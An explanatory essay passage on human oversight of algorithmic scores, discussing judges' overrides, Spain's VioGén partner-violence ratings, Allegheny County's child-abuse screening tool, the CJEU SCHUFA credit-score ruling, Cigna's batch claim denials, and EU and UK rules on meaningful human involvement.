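A judge's freedom to override a score is still valuable if the score is faulty, as child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania showed. But an override improves the decision only if the person making it knows something relevant.

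Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) tested members of the public instead of judges. Participants predicted how defendants would behave, some with an algorithm's advice and some without. Those with the advice made better predictions and wrongly expected trouble from fewer defendants, both black and white. But they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected their predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently.

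### Why the studies disagree

The Dane County judge outperformed the score, while most judges in the larger study did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Both findings can be true, because if about a tenth of judges override well, a study of a single judge may have happened to pick one of them. The Dane County result is strong evidence about that judge's decisions but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

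The researchers also used different algorithms in different ways. Kleinberg and colleagues ranked defendants by risk with a model and compared it with the judges at the same rate of jailing. In Dane County, researchers compared the judge with a harsher grid that had its own threshold. Much of the grid's disadvantage came from where officials had set that threshold. If the county had asked for cash only at a new-arrest score of 6, the shoplifter would have gone home without paying, and the grid might have done better against the judge.

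Green and Chen's participants had little chance to contribute anything, because they read a short, tidy description containing much the same facts the algorithm used. A judge also hears from the lawyers and sees the defendant, which can alert her to an unusual, important fact the algorithm lacks, or distract her. Laboratory studies therefore miss what the best judges add and much of what misleads the worst ones.

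Each study handles jailed defendants differently. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts' random assignment of cases to judges of varying strictness. If a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a strict judge would jail, researchers can see how that kind of defendant behaves. Researchers still have no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so they have to try several assumptions about those defendants.

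In their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This works only if judges know nothing useful beyond the score. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 people with a given score, and 15 of the 60 reoffend. At that rate, 10 of the 40 she jailed would have reoffended. But if she jailed the ones who had threatened a witness, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have. The assumption would then halve the estimate of how much reoffending she prevented. Stevenson and Doleac present that part of their work as tentative.

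The studies do agree that judges rely little on these scores. The Dane County judge went against a quarter of the recommendations, and Kentucky's judges followed theirs less over time. By contrast, the students in Skitka's simulator followed most of the aid's wrong prompts. Judges trust their own experience and can see the facts that produced the score, but reviewers of AI sessions usually have neither advantage.

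### When people and machines together do better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) looked beyond courts. It combined 74 studies that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task, such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence, did not change this.

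Simple arithmetic suggests why human review can make a more accurate machine's decisions worse. Suppose the machine is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 56 cases, only the machine on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. If she always follows the machine, the pair gets 80 right. The pair does better only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. If she trusts herself in half of all disagreements, she corrects 7 errors and introduces 12, so the pair gets 75. A person who is more accurate than the machine can safely keep her own view unless its output gives her a good reason to change it.

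By that pattern, the Dane County judge should have gained from the score. She didn't, perhaps only because it added little to what she could already see in the file.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and argue that the average is too pessimistic. Only ten of the studies gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and so had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

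They measured the gap between the combination and the better performer in standard deviations, where a negative number means the combination did worse. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the gap was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both explanations and answers it was 0.30, but the margin of error is −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study assigned feedback at random, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Still, research on criminal risk shows a similar pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people matched a commercial risk score in an experiment where they learned the right answer after each case, and did considerably worse in experiments where they didn't.

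Judges get lopsided feedback. If a person a judge releases commits a crime, she may see him again in court or read about it in the newspaper, but a man she jailed needlessly can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. The company in the hypothetical review queue example has the reverse problem, because the cases it misses stay hidden. A court could at least tell each judge how the people she released against the recommendation behaved, since it already has the records. To evaluate her decisions to hold people against the recommendation, it would have to compare her with a more lenient judge in the same court.

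## Violence and child-abuse scores in Spain and Pennsylvania

Spanish police use a computed rating to decide how much protection to give women who report violent partners. Unlike the Dane County judge, they rarely depart from the computer's assessment, reportedly changing it in only about one case in twenty. Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also work with a score they may overrule. A software fault produced some wrong scores, which let researchers test whether staff followed them as readily as correct ones.

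### How VioGén rates the danger

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for recording cases of partner violence and estimating the risk that the same man will attack again. Police have used it since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, including whether he used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the past six months, and whether she has told him she wants to leave.

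The computer adds up weighted points, much as the PSA does. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A woman's risk was "unappreciated", or negligible, below 9.4 points, low above 9.4, medium above 21.9, high above 34.7 and extreme above 45.3. The designers chose the cut-offs partly to keep missed cases rare and partly to match the number of women in each level to the resources police had.

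The table shows the main measures in the current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Spain's Interior Ministry, 2025). Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main protection | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, work and children's school | Within 30 days |
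| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Constant police protection in person | Within 72 hours |

Officers may raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture. They may not lower it.

### Women killed after low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with part of a wooden shoe rack. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. The police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them. A court granted a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help,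 the lawyer told him that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Seven weeks after the report, her husband stabbed her to death.

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry refused to release their ratings, but the Times found ratings for 98 of them in a judicial agency's reports. Of those 98 women, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

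In 2024, 83% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. If the ratings were unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have come from those levels, but only 55 did. The other 17% of cases accounted for 43 deaths, so a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though she also had more protection. The comparison is rough, because the deaths occurred over more than a decade and the share of low ratings was higher in earlier years. Still, it suggests that the score separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. Most of the deaths followed low ratings because so many women have them.

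The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. VioGén may well deserve some of the credit, but much else changed in Spain after 2007, and it would be unethical to measure the system's effect by withholding protection from a control group.

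Homicide is also very hard to predict. Since 2019 the form has included a second scale meant to identify women whose partners might kill them. In its developers' study, the scale flagged 84% of the homicide cases and 40% of the others, and 19% of the flagged cases were homicides, which implies that about a tenth of all the cases in the study were homicides. About 0.03% of women who report violence to the police are killed after an assessment. At that rate, roughly one in 1,600 women flagged by the same scale would later be killed.

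The ministry had refused Eticas access to VioGén's data, so Eticas based its audit on public records of 126 women killed after reporting violence between 2009 and 2019. It counted the 71 who had no protection order as cases VioGén had missed. But judges grant protection orders, and the records did not show what rating each woman had received. Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit for this reason in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

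The audit's interviews are more useful, although Eticas cautions that its 31 interviewees do not represent all victims. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many were in shock when they answered it, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third never learned their rating.

A low rating can also influence a court. In 2016 VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge, who was supposed to be a check on the police assessment, refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Another judge told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said that nobody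 has systematically studied how police or courts use the tool.

### What the 95% figure can show

People who argue that Spanish police defer too much to VioGén usually cite the figure that officers keep its rating in about 95% of cases. The Times attributes this figure to officials, but Eticas traces it to a 2014 thesis. If the thesis is the only source, the figure predates both the form used when Hemid reported her husband and the current one.

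Even an up-to-date finding that officers keep 95% of the computer's ratings would not prove that they defer to it too much. For example, two police stations might each assess 1,000 women. At each, the computer rates 50 women too low, and the officers have evidence that would show it. If officers at the first station raise exactly those 50 ratings, while officers at the second raise 50 others and miss all the mistakes, both stations keep 95% of the ratings. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how often officers keep wrong ratings.

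The rules also affect the acceptance rate. Officers cannot lower a rating they think is too high, so some of the 95% may be disagreement that the system cannot record. Officers can also influence the rating before it appears, by deciding how to answer doubtful questions and by completing the form again as they learn more. If an officer worried about a woman interviews her sister, changes three answers from "not known" to "yes" and gets a higher level, he is recorded as accepting the computer's rating.

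Some evidence suggests that officers raise too few ratings. The ministry told the Times that about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. Applied to the mix of active cases in 2021, those rates imply that between nine and ten women in every 100 would report further harm, nearly twice the share whose ratings officers reportedly raise. But what these women told the police may not have distinguished them from the many others with low ratings whose partners did not attack again.

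The ministry could probably test this with its existing records. It replaced the form in 2019, so it could apply the newer weights to old questionnaires, where the questions match, and find women whom the old form had underrated. If officers had raised those women's ratings more often than other women's, they were adding their own judgement.

### The revised system

The ministry began using new software, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in the middle of 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The protocol abolishes the negligible risk level because, the ministry explained, that label did not fit the serious attacks that sometimes followed it. Officers must now try to check a woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and mark as few answers as possible "not known". They have up to 72 hours to complete the version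 of the form that goes to the court. They must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it.

In The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), Natalia Morlas, who leads a victims' rights group, welcomed the changes but wanted close human oversight, because a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines". Abolishing the lowest level, "negligible", means judges will no longer see that rating, but it does not in itself give anyone more protection, since most of the women who would have received it will presumably now be rated low risk.

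Police must now carry out the first reassessment of anyone at medium risk or above within 15 days, a less noticed rule that may matter more. In January 2025, a few months before the protocol took effect, police in Benalmádena rated a woman named Lina at medium risk, which according to the BBC meant a follow-up within 30 days. She died about three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. The new rule would have required police to reassess her before then, though they might have rated her at medium risk again.

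The change did little to officers' power to overrule the computer. They can still only raise its rating, and they still see that rating before giving their own. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), VioGén is likely to count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which would legally require human oversight.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers at the county's hotline decide which ones to investigate. A needless investigation can traumatize a family, but a child can die if call workers don't investigate when they should.

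Child-abuse call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses public records on everyone connected with a call, including welfare history, criminal justice records and mental health services. One model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home, and another estimates how likely another call about the child is. Each estimate becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. A removal score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory", although a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

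The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros. For example, a query might miss a family's three earlier investigations and the father's criminal record, so the worker would see a score of 9 instead of 18. Most of the scores shown were still correct or nearly so.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

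| Score the worker saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory | All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Mandatory | Not mandatory | 57% |

Workers investigated children whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other children with similar displayed scores. If workers had followed the score, the first two rows would be equal. Children whose cases should have been labeled mandatory were as likely to be investigated as those whose cases carried the label, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

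Investigators' later decisions support the workers' choices. Among cases scored 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, the county later provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, but in only 15% of the others.

Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory. Below the top scores, they treated overrated cases much like correctly rated ones. In automation-bias terms, they avoided omission errors better than commission errors.

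The Pennsylvania call screeners also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they investigated 71% of cases correctly labeled mandatory, up from 58%.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and workers were well placed to correct this kind of fault. The fault mainly erased information about a family's past, which workers could still look up. Calls about families with long histories may also have been more alarming. Workers could have reached a sound decision from the call and the records without noticing that a score was wrong. If the model had put too much weight on a fact that was correct in both its data and the records, workers would have had less information to help them correct the score. The "correct" score is also only a prediction, not proof of what was happening in the home.

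### Race and the workers' overrides

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared four years of decisions at the same hotline with what the tool would have done alone. Under the tool alone, Black children would have been investigated more often than white children by a margin of 20%. The workers reduced the margin to 9%. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for factors the score left out.

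County officials called the comparison hypothetical because the tool was never meant to decide alone. This is a fair objection, since the researchers had to assume a score at which the tool would trigger an investigation, and a different cut-off could change the gap. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the work with updated data from the county, and the main finding held.

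A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. Workers could shrink it by investigating more white children who were safe, or by missing Black children who were in danger. A tool trained on past removals may also score Black families higher because the county had watched them more closely.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. With the score, workers may have compared a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

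Cheng and colleagues, who credit the workers with reducing the tool's disparities, compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone. The field experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who did not. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be right if people and scores have different biases and each corrects some of the other's.

### Why the hotline staff could correct the score

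The hotline workers heard the call, which was not an input to the score, and could open the records that the faulty queries had misread. In Spain, the officer who judges the rating also supplied the answers used to calculate it. If a frightened woman says nothing about her husband's threats to kill her, the officer's judgment and the computer's rating will both understate the danger. A woman called Luz told the Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell police everything. Her level rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

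The protocol requires officers to consult other sources, which addresses this problem if they have time to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect the records among the reasons the hotline staff did well. Spanish police may spend hours on one interview, as they did with Escarraman, but a police union told the Times that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the computer more when the pandemic increased their workload. Neither office appears to have published how long staff spend deciding whether a score is right.

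The hotline workers and the Spanish police also differ in experience. The hotline workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later will do as well. Spain may already have reached that stage, since VioGén is now 19 years old and few of the officers using it can have assessed many cases without it. Eticas reported that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers involved specialised in gender violence. Bainbridge raised the same worry about the second generation of operators, but nobody has tested it on Spanish police.

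Overruling the score takes a different kind of effort in each place. A hotline worker who wants to close a mandatory case needs a supervisor to agree, and presumably has to explain why. Workers still closed about a third of those cases, so the rule did not reduce review to a formality. Spain's protocol lets officers raise a rating without a supervisor's approval, and its clauses on doing so do not require written reasons. But raising a woman's rating from low to high commits colleagues to weekly reassessments and frequent checks on the man. Keeping the computer's low rating commits them to much less work and also requires no explanation.

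Requiring a reason only for overrides could discourage officers from disagreeing even further, because it would add work. It might be better to require officers to record their own risk level before they see the computer's, and to explain any difference. Ujué Agudo, who researches how AI influences people's decisions, suggested to the Times that people should decide first. Recording both levels would also give the ministry a record of disagreements, which the 95% figure cannot provide.

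A score may also make officers feel protected from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on police responses to violence against women, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Agudo fears instead that officials will credit the system when it succeeds and blame the people who should have monitored it when it fails. Escarraman's family won a verdict in 2020 that the state had not properly measured the risk or protected her. There are no public figures on how often individual officers face consequences for keeping or raising a rating.

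Allegheny County disclosed its fault and let outside researchers examine the decisions that followed. Spain has a board that reviews fatal cases, according to the Interior Ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, but the ministry has rarely given academics access to VioGén's data. López Ossorio told the BBC that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures. Researchers could check whether officers raise the ratings that turn out to be too low without seeing names or addresses, though there is a real danger that a violent man might look for an address or learn what to hide.

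## The credit score that a court treated as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom German court papers call OQ. The company that had scored her said the choice was the lender's, but lenders generally don't know how the company arrives at its scores. This made it harder to tell who had decided than in the cases of Spanish police officers and Allegheny County's call workers, who know that the decision is theirs, whatever the computer suggests.

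### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how creditworthy people are. It estimates the probability that somebody will repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

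OQ complained to the state of Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

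### The court's reasoning

Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, it was solely automated, and it significantly affected OQ. The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a score, partly because the law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling, which met the second condition.

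The remaining question was the effect on OQ. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's account would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. If SCHUFA only prepares the lender's decision, it makes no decision itself and owes no explanation. The lender does make a decision but can't explain the score, because it doesn't have the formula. It might also argue that its decision wasn't automated because an employee signed the refusal. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the formula. The lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory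 acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency now has to comply with Article 22, where previously only the lender might have had to.

The ruling also makes it harder for a bank to defend itself by pointing to a nominal human reviewer. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that even if people took part in the banks' decisions, they followed the score almost every time, which was enough for the court to treat the score as the decision.

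But the court's test measures how much influence a score has, which reveals little about how well anyone checks it. Suppose three banks each receive 1,000 applications with low scores. Staff at the first bank refuse 990 without reading them. Staff at the second study every applicant's accounts and also refuse 990, because the score is usually right. Staff at the third refuse 600. Under the court's test, the score seems to be the decision at the first two banks, although only the first bank's review is nominal. The high acceptance rate of VioGén's ratings is hard to interpret for the same reason.

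At the third bank, the same score may not be a decision. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to see. The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", and the threshold could lie anywhere between the third bank's reliance and that of the other two. An agency might ask its customers to promise not to rely on the score, but the promise would help only to the extent that they actually reviewed the scores.

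The ruling did not ban credit scores, since one of the three exceptions may apply. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency creates one.

### What counts as human involvement

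The word "solely" in Article 22 gives an institution a reason to add a person to the process, however little that person does. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how regulators tried to prevent this. A working party of the EU's data protection authorities said human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said a decision still falls under the rule if a person has only "rubberstamped" it.

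Green finds three requirements across several such documents. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the machine, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. A loan officer probably meets them if she can approve an applicant with a low score, knows which kinds of debt lower the score, and reads the payslips.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the types of human involvement in AI systems, reads Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to be part of the decision process. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, which they can do by watching it and stepping in when necessary, without handling every case. An overseer who notices that refusals have doubled in one postcode may protect applicants better than a clerk who signs each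 refusal without reading it.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. The paper warns that auditors could turn these duties into a checklist that is easy to apply but does little to reduce the risks.

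Article 14 also requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the act names, and probably the first that any EU law has named. They see a mismatch, because the provider has to make awareness possible but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and has to assign competent people to oversee it. If a bank gives its loan officers two minutes to review each file, the software company can do little to change that.

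Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the duty would be easy to enforce. To prove that an officer relied too much on a score, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They propose that the technical standards for the act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. This would help, because awareness of the bias was only a partial remedy in Skitka's experiments.

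### Later in Brussels, looser in London

Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among the areas affected. The rules for stand-alone systems in these areas will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, and says lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards before the duties began. Until December 2027, a rejected borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

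Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test that the EU leaves to guidance. But the Act is more lenient towards solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in force since February 5, 2026.

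If OQ applied to a British bank today, the bank could refuse her automatically on the basis of her score without relying on any of the three EU exceptions, unless the decision used sensitive data such as health records. It would have to tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. To avoid these duties by involving a person from the start, the bank would have to give that person the authority to change the outcome before it took effect, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In a draft assessment of its new guidance, ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful.

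A right to request human review after a decision protects only the people who request it. Green objects that it puts the burden of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to do so. An American health insurer estimated how many people would use such a right.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that for some of these reviews Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a computer to check claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. The list was called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The computer marked claims that didn't match for refusal, and one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, signed the refusals in batches. One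 former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas ten minutes a claim would have taken 50,000 hours. Cigna had the figures because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared claims.

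Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, who is also a physician. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read his records and found it justified. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. If a tenth of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and patients appealed at that rate whether or not the refusal was wrong, 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong refusals would have reached someone who might read the patient's records.

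Nobody read the files the first time because of the cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that refusing a claim the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. A proper review would therefore have cost more than paying the claim, so refusing it saved money only if the review was nominal.

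Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment by approving correctly coded claims automatically, and that nobody loses care because the review happens after treatment. In a statement read out in a television interview on OPB, it added that the process leaves its doctors time for more complex reviews. The list may also be right most of the time, since a fixed rule is at least consistent, and the reporting did not establish how many refusals were mistaken. But that is a reason to be open about using the list to decide claims, because a doctor's signature on the letter implies that a doctor has considered the patient's case.

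### The lawsuits and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits in March 2025 but let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that he dismissed those claims because the patients had not identified the terms of their health plans that entitled them to payment. He allowed a claim that Cigna breached its duty to act in the interests of the plans' members.

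Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed the claims of three patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated them. The case is named after one of the three, Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A patient who gets a refusal letter can't tell whether a doctor read the file, a computer matched two codes, or something else went wrong, much as OQ could not tell why her score was low.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to help pay for common, cheap tests and treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to let them argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order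 to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). A ruling on whether such fast reviews were lawful is therefore unlikely before late 2027. A related case is under way in Connecticut.

Some states have acted sooner. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review a claim individually before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only licensed clinicians decide medical necessity, so an insurer may not leave the decision to AI.

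Arizona's wording seems to rule out signing refusals in batches of 50. It sets no minimum time, though, so a doctor who opened each file for five seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually. Regulators could ask insurers for the kind of timing records that exposed Cigna. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

### Green's case against oversight rules

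Green thinks tightening such rules does not address the problem. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence is against this, including research on automation bias, judges' overrides and the effect of explanations.

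His larger complaint is that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm to decide alone, they should improve it or stop using it, but they can point to a human reviewer and adopt it anyway. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame. After a wrong match by a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

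Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. He argues that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which is what the court forbade. This is a little harsh, because a factor can change the outcome of a few close cases without determining most sentences. But the score does look pointless, because the court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score.

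Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He cites as a model Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Under such a rule, the Home Office would have had to test how caseworkers handle faulty asylum summaries before introducing the system.

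*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of this evidence but argues that oversight can work, and that for it to do so, overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign, but they had no patient file in front of them and a scorecard that tracked their speed. Allegheny County's call workers had the records and the call itself, and Green acknowledges that they corrected many wrong scores. On this view, a law should specify the conditions, because having a person present doesn't guarantee any of them.

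Green's argument is also narrower than his title suggests. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The evidence he cites is therefore only a weak objection to having people monitor a system's overall results, which Article 14 permits and his own proposal includes.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to assess. He shows that officials defend their tools by pointing to human discretion. Allegheny County, for instance, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. He does not show that the county would otherwise have abandoned the tool. His remedy also has a drawback, because people continue to make mistakes that a good algorithm might have prevented while it waits for approval.

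### The Commission's experiment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, and its research centre tested whether human overseers correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return.

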